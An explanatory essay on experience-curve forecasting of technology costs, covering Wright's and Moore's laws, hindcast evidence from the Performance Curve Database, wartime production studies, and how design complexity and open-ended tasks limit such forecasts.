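# When task complexity breaks experience-curve forecasts of technology cost

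## What an experience curve forecasts and what it takes for granted

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to the total number of units that producers have made so far. Forecasters extend the curve to predict the unit cost after many more have been made. The practice began with aircraft. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence. The cost fell steeply at first and then more gently, and the curves looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, years of data-gathering gave Wright fewer than 150 airplanes to plot in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

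A straight line on logarithmic scales means that cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number built doubles. Wright put the fall at about 20%, a figure that engineers widely adopted, as Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of airliner production. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, later turned the idea into a general account of business costs. Its evidence came from semiconductors, according to BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. The cost of solar panels also falls by about 20% with each doubling of the number installed, as Clancy points out in *How useful are learning curves, really?* It is much less clear whether such curves can forecast the cost of work that is intricate, made to order or hard to describe, and the answer depends on the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

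McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, keep the data apart from any theory about its shape. In their usage, an experience curve is the plot of unit cost against cumulative production, whatever it looks like. Wright's law is the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law:

c(x) = c1 · x^(−α)

Here x is cumulative production, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent α measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α), is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling.

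With α = 0.32, roughly Wright's own value, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. After ten doublings, the factory has made 1,024 units and the unit cost is about $11. Another ten doublings would lower it to about $1.20, but the factory would have to make more than a million units.

According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US military thesis, Wright's own hypothesis concerned the cumulative average labour cost, the average over every airplane built so far. The slope is the same for the cost of the latest unit. If the average cost of x units is c1 · x^(−α), their total cost is c1 · x^(1−α), and the derivative of that total, the cost of the latest unit, is (1 − α) · c1 · x^(−α). With α = 0.32, the latest unit costs 68% of the average, and both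 fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles.

Explaining why cost falls is harder. Wright listed the growing skill of the workers, fewer changes to disrupt their work, set-up time spread over more airplanes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that this list matches almost point for point the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for a pin factory's productivity. Smith, however, was writing about the scale of production. In most data sets the rate of output and the cumulative total rise together, so a regression cannot easily distinguish learning from growth in scale. Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. A forecaster doesn't need the explanation as long as whatever lowered costs in the past keeps lowering them.

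### Wright's law and Moore's law

The main alternative to an experience curve is a Moore's-law forecast, which assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage per year, regardless of how much is produced. The name comes from the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model this decline as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost drops each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and each shock carries over into later years.

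The two methods sound like opposed theories, but they agree whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows at a constant rate r, so that x(t) = x0 · e^(rt). Wright's law then gives

c(t) = c1 · (x0 · e^(rt))^(−α)

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−αrt)

The second line is a Moore's-law forecast in which cost falls at the constant rate μ = αr. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues confirmed it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). In their solar-module data, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and α was 0.380. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, which matches the rate at which prices fell.

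Cumulative production often grows at a steady exponential rate because a running total smooths out good and bad years, so past data seldom strongly favour either Wright's law or Moore's law. The forecasts would differ if manufacturers held yearly output flat. Cumulative production would then grow by a smaller percentage each year, so Wright's law would predict a slower fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before. Wright's law is therefore the better tool for a government that wants to estimate how much a subsidy for extra solar panels would lower their cost, provided that production causes the fall in cost. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more.

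### Four conditions

Both methods extrapolate a number, which must measure the same thing throughout. An experience-curve forecast also requires producers to learn something from production that they can use again. Four conditions cover these requirements.

An experience curve assumes that the unit of output stays the same. A bakery that switches from loaves to wedding cakes cannot meaningfully compare its cost per item before and after. The Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well for as long as Ford made it, but the better models that came next cost more. The construction costs of American coal-fired power plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and rose from 1970 to 1990, and McNerney and colleagues argue that pollution controls had changed the plants so much that they were no longer really the same product. A changing unit can even make the whole curve slope upwards. In *The cost-quantity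 relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”*, Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew found that the prices of quite a few Indian products rose with cumulative quantity, which they attributed to better quality.

Experience-curve forecasts also assume that experience with one unit helps with the next. Benkard studied the L-1011 airliner, of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th aircraft, direct labour had fallen to about one-sixth of what the first had needed, but then it rose again. Benkard considers a strike, hoarded labour and scale effects as explanations, but finds better support for two others: Lockheed lost experience when workers left, and skills built up on one version of the aircraft only partly transferred to another. Irwin and Klenow (1994) looked for learning that passed from one generation of memory chip to the next, and found marginally significant evidence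 of it in only two of seven generations.

The third condition is reliable feedback, which means people can judge an attempt quickly and correctly. A locksmith who cuts a key can try it in the lock and know within seconds whether it works. Someone who prunes an apple tree waits months for the crop, and even then cannot tell how much of it is due to the weather. Feedback is important in one interpretation of the curve that Mishina describes, where cumulative output is a proxy for what engineers hear from the shop floor about their process. Under that interpretation, attempts that nobody can judge add very little experience, even if there are many of them.

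Finally, the measured cost must include everything the buyer needs. In McNerney and colleagues' study of coal-fired electricity, the price of coal fluctuated for more than a century with no trend up or down. However cheaply engineers learn to build the plants, the price of coal puts a floor under the price of the electricity. If half of a $100 bill falls by 20% per doubling and the other half stays constant, ten doublings bring the bill to about $55. A forecast that applied the 20% decline to the whole bill would give $11.

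Mishina's bomber data show that labour hours can fall much faster than price. Between September 1941 and August 1944, Boeing's Seattle plant cut the direct labour in a B-17 airframe from 142,837 hours to 15,316, a fall of almost nine-tenths. The price the government paid Boeing fell only 40%, from $242,200 for the first bomber of the production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials accounted for most of an airplane's cost, and the later bombers were much improved. A forecaster who used only the labour curve to predict what the air force would pay would have expected far too large a drop.

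### Three meanings of "complex"

People call a task complex for quite different reasons, and the reasons bear on the four conditions in different ways.

A jet engine is complex because its parts depend on one another. A hotter combustion chamber needs different turbine blades, and those need different cooling. Design complexity, d, is the number of parts that engineers must change together to improve any one of them. All four conditions can still hold when d is high, because the factory can still make identical engines and test each one on a bench within hours. But improvements are harder to find, and one model of the search for them predicts a smaller α, with cost still following a power law.

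Kitchens that a joiner builds to measure are complex in another way. No two rooms are alike, so part of the work on each job is new. Customisation is the degree to which producers must redesign each unit for its user or site. It weakens the assumptions that the unit stays the same and that experience carries over from one unit to the next, but it need not invalidate them. Benkard points out that commercial aircraft makers customise every unit, even within a single version of a model, and the labour needed to build an L-1011 still fell by five-sixths before it began to rise. Much depends on how much of the work is redesign.

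The remaining meaning of complexity is open-endedness. A task is open-ended when people cannot fully describe its acceptable results in advance, however few parts it has. A wedding speech is short and simple to deliver, yet nobody can write a test beforehand that every good speech would pass and every bad one would fail. Such tasks threaten the assumption of a constant unit, since two speeches of equal length may differ in worth by any amount. They also weaken feedback, because judges disagree or change their minds. And the customer spends time reading drafts and sending them back, which the speechwriter's invoice does not include.

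A product can be complex in one of these senses and simple in the others. A memory chip has a vast number of interdependent parts, but its maker produces millions of identical copies to an exact specification. A tailor's suit is made to fit only one person, but that person can check the fit in a mirror.

### Slow curves and broken forecasts

An experience curve can forecast costs well even when the learning rate is low. Lafond and colleagues estimate α at 0.071 for wind turbines, which means that costs fall about 5% with each doubling of cumulative production. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, they estimate 0.680, or about 38% per doubling. In a typical year, turbine costs departed from Wright's law by about 5%, while DRAM costs departed from it by a factor of nearly one and a half. Turbine costs hardly changed, and a forecaster could have predicted that with some confidence.

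A forecast breaks when actual costs fall outside the model's error range more often than the model allows, or when there is no constant product whose cost could be forecast. The first kind of break can be identified only if the model gives an error range. In the simplest version of a Moore's-law forecast, the expected squared error (in logarithms) is K² · (τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. With five yearly changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30, so the typical error is about five and a half times the typical yearly shock. A cost can therefore land far from the central forecast without breaking it. Even a miss outside the range shows little unless misses are repeated, because a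 95% range should miss one time in twenty.

The two kinds of trouble differ between a factory that makes one size of steel bolt and a firm that offers to fix whatever is wrong with a client's business. Suppose the factory's cost per bolt falls by only 3% each time its cumulative output doubles. After ten doublings, its bolts cost about 26% less than the first ones did. The comparison is fair because the millionth bolt has the same thread and grade of steel as the first. When a machinist finds a better setting, every later bolt benefits. A gauge quickly identifies bad bolts, and buyers need to spend very little on a bolt beyond its price. A forecast that the next doubling will cut the cost by another 3% is probably right.

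A consulting firm's first three clients are a bakery whose flour arrives late, a law practice whose partners have stopped speaking to each other, and a shop that is losing customers to a rival across the road. The firm can divide its spending by the number of clients, plot the result against the cumulative total, and perhaps get a good straight line on logarithmic scales, because its staff get faster at interviews and at writing reports. But the line gives the cost of an engagement, and engagements differ in how much they help the client get a business that works. If the shop recovers a year later, the reason may be the advice, or the rival may have closed. If the advice was bad, the client bears the loss, which never appears in the firm's books.

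The firm may be efficient and quick to learn. Its cost per client might fall by 30% with each doubling, ten times the factory's rate, but nobody could use that trend to predict what the next business will cost to fix. The firm could still forecast the cost of some of its work. If every job begins by reconciling the client's accounts with the bank's statements, the firm could reasonably plot an experience curve for that step alone, because it has a clear end point and can be checked immediately.

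## How accurate the forecasts have been for standard products

Experience-curve forecasts are most likely to be accurate for factories that make one unchanging product, as the bolt maker does. Researchers test these forecasts with hindcasts, in which they fit a model to the early years of a product's history, forecast the later years, and compare the result with the known costs. A useful test needs many products with long records of both cost and output. Three connected studies take most of their data from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute.

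### What is in the Performance Curve Database

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled records for 62 technologies, grouped into chemicals, hardware, energy and other products. Each record lists the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit and the quantity produced each year. They searched research articles, government reports and market research, and included every product they could find that kept the same functional unit throughout and had at least ten years of both figures with no gaps. The longest records cover 39 years.

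Baselight, an online data platform, republishes a later version of the data, which gives the price of urea in 1966 dollars per pound and that of Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that some of the series give prices instead of costs, and that for milk and cars they use a measure of performance in place of cost.

Few production records start with the first unit made, so Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing production by dividing output in the first recorded year by its growth rate. If a product's recorded output starts at 100 tons a year, this gives 1,000 tons of earlier production at 10% annual growth and 10,000 tons at 1%. For slow-growing products, the estimate makes up most of the cumulative total, which has odd effects on their experience exponents.

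### How large the errors were

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas: Wright's law, Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula by Goddard in which cost depends only on that year's output (so that it falls only through economies of scale), and two combinations. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data up to that point and forecast every later year in the record. One combination, the economist William Nordhaus's mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it. The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors.

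Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was slightly worse at short horizons, so scale probably explains much of what looks like learning. Differences between products were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so the choice of formula mattered little. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast.

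Forecasts made ten years ahead typically miss by a factor of one and a half, so if the forecast was $10, the actual cost was typically around $7 or $15. Twenty years ahead, the typical miss is a factor of nearly three. These factors follow from Nagy and colleagues' finding that error grows by about 2.5% a year, meaning that the square root of the logarithmic error starts at between 0.16 and 0.19 and rises by about 0.025 each year. After ten years the square root is about 0.42. Squaring it gives an error of 0.18 in base-10 logarithms, which is a factor of one and a half.

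Part of that error comes from the method. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all the past data and forecast from the line, even when the latest price was well above or below it. Solar power had become more expensive just before their data ended, so their forecast for the following year dropped abruptly. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest recorded price instead. They also wanted to estimate how wrong the next forecast was likely to be, which requires a theory of the errors.

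### Why the error grows with the horizon

In the simplest random walk, the yearly shocks are independent, and each has variance K². A forecaster with m past yearly changes estimates the trend by averaging them. An average of m independent figures has variance K²/m, so the estimated trend will be slightly off. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the trend by τ, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ²:

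variance from a mistaken trend = K² · τ²/m

During those τ years, new shocks also arrive. Each one adds K², and none of them fades:

variance from future shocks = K² · τ

The future shocks have nothing to do with the past ones that distorted the trend, so the variances add up to the formula for a Moore's-law forecast:

expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Most of the forecast error comes from future shocks when the horizon is shorter than the record, and from error in the estimated trend when it is longer. In practice the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes, and the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 with five changes and 1.07 with thirty-three.

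Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes in their record, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15. At that rate, the logarithm should fall by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030, which takes the price to about 15 cents. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.76, or a factor of 2.1 in either direction, so the price would probably lie between 7 and 32 cents. With only five yearly changes in the record, the typical error would be a factor of 3.7.

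To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 products, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, probably because shocks are not independent. A year in which cost falls unusually fast tends to be followed by another, so shocks accumulate faster than the simple model assumes. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it to 0.63, and the spread of the errors then agreed with the theory.

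This evidence supports the shape of the error growth better than its size. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, but the values they measured for individual products averaged only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. For solar modules, the correction raises the typical error in 2030 from a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. It also raises the chance that modules will cost more than in 2013 from roughly 1% to the 5% that Farmer and Lafond published.

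Over long horizons, the forecasts were slightly too optimistic: costs fell less than predicted, although this bias is statistically significant only beyond 11 years. Forecasts for energy technologies have instead been too pessimistic. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a 2021 study compared expert judgement and extrapolation for six energy technologies, and every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

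### Wright's law against Moore's law

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law for 51 products. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose output had not grown. The two laws nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to judge by. Even that lead overstates its advantage in practice, because the test used the true future production figures, which a forecaster in real time would have to guess.

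The tie arises because cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in annual production. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows at an average rate g, with random variation, the variance of cumulative production's growth rate is about tanh(g/2) times the variance of production's growth rate. For growth of 10% a year, that is about one-twentieth. In the data for PVC, a plastic, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.136 for output and 0.024 for cumulative output.

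Wright's law is better suited to forecasting the effect of a subsidy, but these forecasts carry a larger error. In Lafond and colleagues' version of the error formula, the trend term grows with the square of the ratio of future to past growth in cumulative production. For a ten-year forecast based on ten past changes, the bracket in the formula is 10 + 10 = 20 if production keeps growing at its old rate. If a subsidy doubles the growth rate, the bracket becomes 10 + 40 = 50, and the typical error is nearly 60% larger.

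The hindcasts cannot test whether production causes the fall in cost, because production in the database rarely departed from its trend. If something else was lowering costs, Wright's law could forecast well for decades and still fail when a government raised production to lower costs.

### Experience or the passage of time

Nordhaus made this objection in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate it as a small model. Cost falls for two reasons. Experience lowers it with a true exponent b, and progress elsewhere in the economy lowers it by a rate a each year, however much the industry makes. Demand grows by a rate d of its own accord, and by a further ε per cent for each 1% fall in price. A researcher who ignores the outside progress and fits Wright's law to the data will then find

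measured exponent = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Outside progress cuts cost by 3% a year, demand grows by 3% a year on its own, and each 1% off the price brings 1% more sales. Output then grows by 6% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. That corresponds to a learning rate of 29%, even though none of the fall in cost comes from experience. A forecast that assumed business as usual would be perfectly accurate, but a government that paid to double output, hoping to cut cost by 29%, would get no reduction from the extra output.

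*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports Nordhaus's conclusion that researchers generally overestimate the experience-curve exponent, and that realistic values lie between 0 and 0.5. Research spending causes a similar confusion. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that a curve with cumulative production as its only variable attributes all savings from research to production experience.

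A regression that includes both time and experience cannot reliably separate their effects when cumulative production grows smoothly. The two variables are then almost perfectly correlated, so a small change in the data can shift most of the credit for falling costs from one to the other. To separate them, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American production during the Second World War, when battlefield needs determined military orders, which surged and then dropped. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut back sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout. If economies of scale had caused the decline, labour per car should have risen when output fell.

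They assembled three data sets. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly for aircraft, with some ships and vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products of all kinds. The third consists of price indices for contracts in the branches of the War Department. For each data set, they regressed the change in cost on the change in experience, first alone and then with a steady time trend.

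| Data | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and changes that happened regardless of it contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Nordhaus was right that a simple experience curve overstates how much extra production lowers costs. In the unit-cost and contract data, the learning rate falls by around 40% once the regression includes time, but it does not fall to zero, as it would if experience were only a proxy for time.

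The labour data give the strongest support, because their estimates barely change when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer change the statistical model. The effect in the contract data disappears if each branch can have its own time trend, but the data cover so few branches that this result is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Contract prices are, however, closer than labour hours to what a buyer pays. The results also depend on the assumed level of pre-war experience, and under other plausible assumptions the share due to time could reach about 70%.

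Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly data on research spending for individual products, so their measure of experience may include the effects of research that grew alongside production. Their time trend may also include lessons from other factories as well as general scientific progress. Most wartime factories built fixed designs in huge numbers, while today's experience curves often cover a succession of designs, so the wartime proportions do not necessarily apply to them. The effect also varied a great deal between products, so a positive average does not guarantee that any particular subsidy will work.

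### Simple products that do not learn

A standard unit and quick feedback make it possible to forecast costs, but they don't make costs fall. Of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond started with, 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, American corn, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. A barrel of oil or a bushel of corn is as easy to specify as anything in the database. Farmer and Lafond also mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Mineral producers certainly learn, but they also use up the easiest deposits first, which may cancel what they gain.

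*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) puts the experience-curve exponent for most minerals and fossil fuels at about zero. For products that do improve, it cites a 1984 survey by Dutton and Thomas, who found that the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Over ten doublings of output, a $100 product would fall to $60 at the bottom of that range and to 60 cents at the top. A forecaster therefore needs a product's own history to predict how fast it will get cheaper, because knowing that it is standard helps very little.

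Milk shows how an exponent can mislead. Its cost fell by only about 2% a year over nearly eight decades, yet Lafond and colleagues estimate its exponent at 2.6, the second highest of their 51 products. Taken literally, that exponent means costs fall by more than 80% with each doubling of cumulative production. But milk output hardly grows, and after the correction for earlier production, the cumulative total grows even more slowly, at about 0.7% a year, so a doubling takes roughly a century. The exponent is large because it is a small rate of improvement divided by an even smaller growth rate.

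Products that improve slowly also tend to have steadier costs. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, which explains 87% of the variation in shock size between products. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the simple error formula gives a typical error of about 13% for milk and a factor of eight for DRAM.

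### What the database leaves out

Farmer and Lafond ran their hindcasts only on the 53 products that had improved, and they judged improvement from each product's whole record, including the years being forecast. Someone forecasting in the middle of the record could not have known which products would qualify, and nuclear electricity would have been a candidate. The published errors are therefore somewhat too favourable as a guide to a new product. This probably doesn't invalidate the results, since Nagy and colleagues applied no such filter and still found that costs were forecastable, even though their 62 technologies included refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond later dropped.

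Problems with the database itself are harder to correct. Lafond and colleagues warn that it comes from previously published experience curves and probably has a strong sample bias. Researchers are more likely to publish a clear downward trend than data with no clear trend. Failed products are also mostly absent, because a technology abandoned after four years cannot supply ten years of figures.

Nearly three-quarters of the 53 improving products are chemicals or metals, and most of the chemical series come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. These series end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of raw materials for many of the products. Farmer and Lafond checked their results by repeatedly discarding a random half of the products, and the growth of the errors did not change. The result therefore does not depend on a handful of products, but this check cannot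 test whether it holds for kinds of product outside the collection.

The hindcasts leave out one-off projects, such as tunnels and court cases, because these have no cumulative output to plot. They also leave out most work whose result differs from client to client, because a product must keep the same functional unit to be included. That rule is sensible, but it limits the hindcasts to products for which someone has already defined a consistent unit of output, which is the difficulty with open-ended tasks.

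The forecasts worked even though the rule that a product should stay the same over time was not strictly followed. Television sets, for example, improved enormously over the years, but the database still counts them as one product. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws add noise, so forecasts based on truly constant units would very likely be more accurate. Their results would then be a lower bound on achievable accuracy.

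That argument holds for products whose quality drifts, and it suggests that an experience-curve forecast can still work when the unit being priced changes moderately. However, the model was tested only on the recorded price of a television set. The database has no figures for the cost of a given picture quality, so nobody checked whether the model forecast that too. Ignoring changes in quality may be acceptable for televisions, since a buyer in any year gets a device that shows the same broadcasts. But for legal advice, as for the consulting firm's engagements, quality is most of what the client cares about.

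Farmer and Lafond could test their formula on short records only because they assumed that every technology follows the same kind of random process, with its own trend and volatility. Borrowing an error range from other products depends on the same assumption. The 53 products support it for things like polystyrene and transistors. No comparable set of hindcasts exists for open-ended work, so a forecaster who uses the formula there is relying on an analogy.

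Farmer and Lafond's database includes something close to a service, DNA sequencing, measured as the cost of reading one human-size genome. That cost fell faster than any other they studied, more than halving in an average year. Reading a genome involves difficult chemistry and a great deal of computing, but the result has a fixed length and a laboratory can check it by reading the same sample again. Hospitals also need someone to interpret the genome for a particular patient, but that work has no unit and the database has no price for it.

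## Products whose parts depend on one another

Genome sequencing and wind turbines are both intricate, but sequencing became cheaper far faster. One possible explanation is that engineers can improve some products one part at a time, while in others changing one part forces changes to many more. Design complexity, d, is the number of parts that must change together, including the one engineers set out to improve, so d is 1 when they can improve every part alone.

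A product can have many parts and a low d. A public library may own 100,000 books, but the librarian can replace any of them with a cheaper edition without changing the rest. A mechanical watch has far fewer parts, but a thicker mainspring may need a wider barrel, stronger gears and a deeper case.

A product with a low d can still be hard to specify. The host of a party can swap any song on the playlist without changing the others, but cannot write down in advance which playlists will keep people dancing.

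### Searching at random for cheaper methods

The theory linking d to the experience curve began with *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986), which models a factory with only one process to improve. It assumes that workers try new methods at random from a fixed set of possibilities and keep a new method only if it is cheaper than the current one.

Suppose each method's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the starting cost. After trying t random methods, the factory uses the cheapest, which costs on average 1/(1 + t) of the starting cost, or one-tenth after 9 tries and one-hundredth after 99. Once t is large, doubling the number of tries cuts the average cost about in half, which is a power law with α = 1.

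This is because successes become rarer as the cost falls. If the current cost is a fraction c of the starting cost, the next try has a probability c of beating it. A success cuts the cost in half on average, however low the cost already is, but the factory has to wait longer and longer for the next one. In 1,000 tries it should expect only seven or eight successes.

Muth's theory also accounts for a slow start, irregular gains and an eventual end to cost reduction, which comes because a fixed set of methods has a cheapest member. Wright's law has no such end, so extending it far enough would predict savings that never came. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016), Muth argued that data on fixed designs do level off. Most forecasts, however, cover a succession of designs, and a new design can bring new methods to try.

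*The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000) extended the search to factories with many operations. It treated production as a recipe, meaning a complete description of the engineering process. In a recipe, changing one step can alter the cost of neighbouring steps. A bakery that buys a hotter oven, for example, may save time but need a wetter dough. With well-chosen parameter values, the simulated factories reproduced the experience curves found in real data. This is only modest support for the model, because with six parameters it could probably reproduce many other curves.

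### From interdependence to a learning rate

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model until they could solve it with algebra. Their product has n parts, and a change to any part affects d parts, including itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Engineers pick a part at random.
2. They identify its cluster, which is the part itself and the d − 1 others that it affects.
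3. They redesign every part in the cluster, and each gets a new random cost.
4. They keep the redesign only if the total cost of the cluster falls.

Suppose a pump costs $4, its motor $5 and its housing $3, a total of $12. A new pump costs $2, but it needs a $6 motor and a $5 housing. The total would rise to $13, so the engineers reject the change.

McNerney and colleagues also use a parameter, γ, to measure how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The chance that a random new version costs less than some low target cost is proportional to the target raised to the power γ. Halving the target therefore halves the chance of meeting it when γ = 1 and cuts that chance to a quarter when γ = 2.

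For a cluster that now costs C, the d new costs must add up to less than C. Each part contributes a factor of C^γ to the chance of that, so

chance of success ∝ C^(γd)

With two parts and γ = 1, the possible pairs of new costs fill a square, and the pairs that add up to less than C fill a triangle in its corner with an area of C²/2. With three parts, the possible combinations fill a cube, and those that add up to less than C fill a pyramid in its corner with a volume proportional to C³.

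A success lowers the cost by an amount proportional to C. The expected change per attempt is the chance of success times the saving, where m is the number of attempts and K is a constant:

dC/dm = −K · C^(γd + 1)

Dividing both sides by C^(γd + 1) and integrating shows that C^(−γd) grows in proportion to m once m is large. Therefore

C ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

If the number of attempts is proportional to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with α = 1/(γd). The clusters are all alike, so the cost of the whole product follows the same law. With γ = 1, the formula gives these results:

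| Design complexity d | Exponent α | Learning rate | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost of a $100 product after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times | $0.10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times | $10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% | 1,024 times | $50 |

A product in which each change affects three parts has roughly the learning rate that Wright found for airplanes. If each change affects ten parts, the cost falls very slowly, but it still follows a power law that a forecaster can extend in the same way.

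The number of parts, n, does not appear in the formula for α, but it affects how long the curve takes to reach its final slope. In the model, cost is almost flat at first, then bends downwards and becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales. The flat stretch lasts longer when there are more parts, so a forecaster who fits Wright's law to the early years of a product with many parts will probably underestimate how fast its cost will fall later.

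### Parts that hold back the rest

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect almost none. A car maker can change the door handles without much trouble, but a new engine may require a different gearbox, cooling system and mountings.

A part can improve when engineers pick it, or when they pick another part whose cluster includes it. Attempts to improve small clusters succeed most often, so in the long run each part improves at a pace set by the smallest cluster that contains it. The bottleneck is the part whose smallest cluster is largest. McNerney and colleagues show that the size of that cluster replaces d in the formula for α.

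Suppose a $100 product has $90 of parts with d = 2 and a $10 bottleneck part with d = 4. Its cost falls by 28% at the first doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, the d = 2 parts cost $2.81 and the bottleneck costs $1.77. After twenty, they cost 9 cents and 31 cents, and the learning rate has dropped to 19%. Extending the original 28% rate would have given a forecast of 14 cents for the whole product, which costs 40 cents.

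Bottlenecks also make progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell steadily because their fluctuations averaged out. In another, a single part had a smallest cluster of four, while no other part's exceeded two. That part came to account for most of the cost. Improvements to it were rare but could be large, so the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped.

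Jumps of this kind make forecasts less accurate even when the average trend is the same. Suppose the costs of two products both fall by an average of 10% a year. One falls by 10% every year. The other has a one-in-ten chance each year of falling by 65%, and otherwise stays the same. With 30 years of data on the jumpy product, the error formula for a ten-year Moore's-law forecast gives a typical error of a factor of three, compared with almost none for the steady product.

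Short records are riskier. If a forecaster's record for the jumpy product covers only five year-to-year steps, there is a 59% chance that it shows no change in cost. In that case, the forecaster would naturally predict a constant cost with almost no error range, and the next jump would fall far outside it. An error range estimated from other products would be a better guide. Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes of trend, but their data contain several clear ones, so the forecast errors they measured include the effect of such changes. They concluded that these breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting impossible.

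Interdependence spread evenly across a design has a much milder effect. In Basnet and Magee's design-theory model, a higher d reduces the yearly improvement and the random variation around it in the same proportion. This fits the hindcast data, in which slow-improving products have steadier costs. An evenly interdependent product should therefore get cheaper slowly and fairly predictably.

### Measuring interdependence

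The formula explains a learning rate only if researchers can measure d without using the learning rate. A rate of 20% implies that γd is about 3, which could mean three linked parts of ordinary difficulty or a single isolated part that is very hard to improve. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is hard to measure on its own. They suggest comparing many technologies and assuming that differences in γ average out.

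Engineers can record d in a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every part. A mark means that a change to the column's part affects the row's part, so the marks in a column show the size of that part's cluster. The value of d depends on how finely engineers divide the product. Treating a car's whole electrical system as one part will give a different d from listing every wire and switch. Definitions of a part also vary. According to *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, engineers link physical components and process steps, while researchers who study innovation link pieces of knowledge.

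Researchers have to interview many engineers to fill in such a grid. This is expensive, and it may be impossible for products designed decades ago. When the theory appeared in 2011, Trancik told MIT News that the team was still working on the empirical analysis. She thought the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival solar cell designs.

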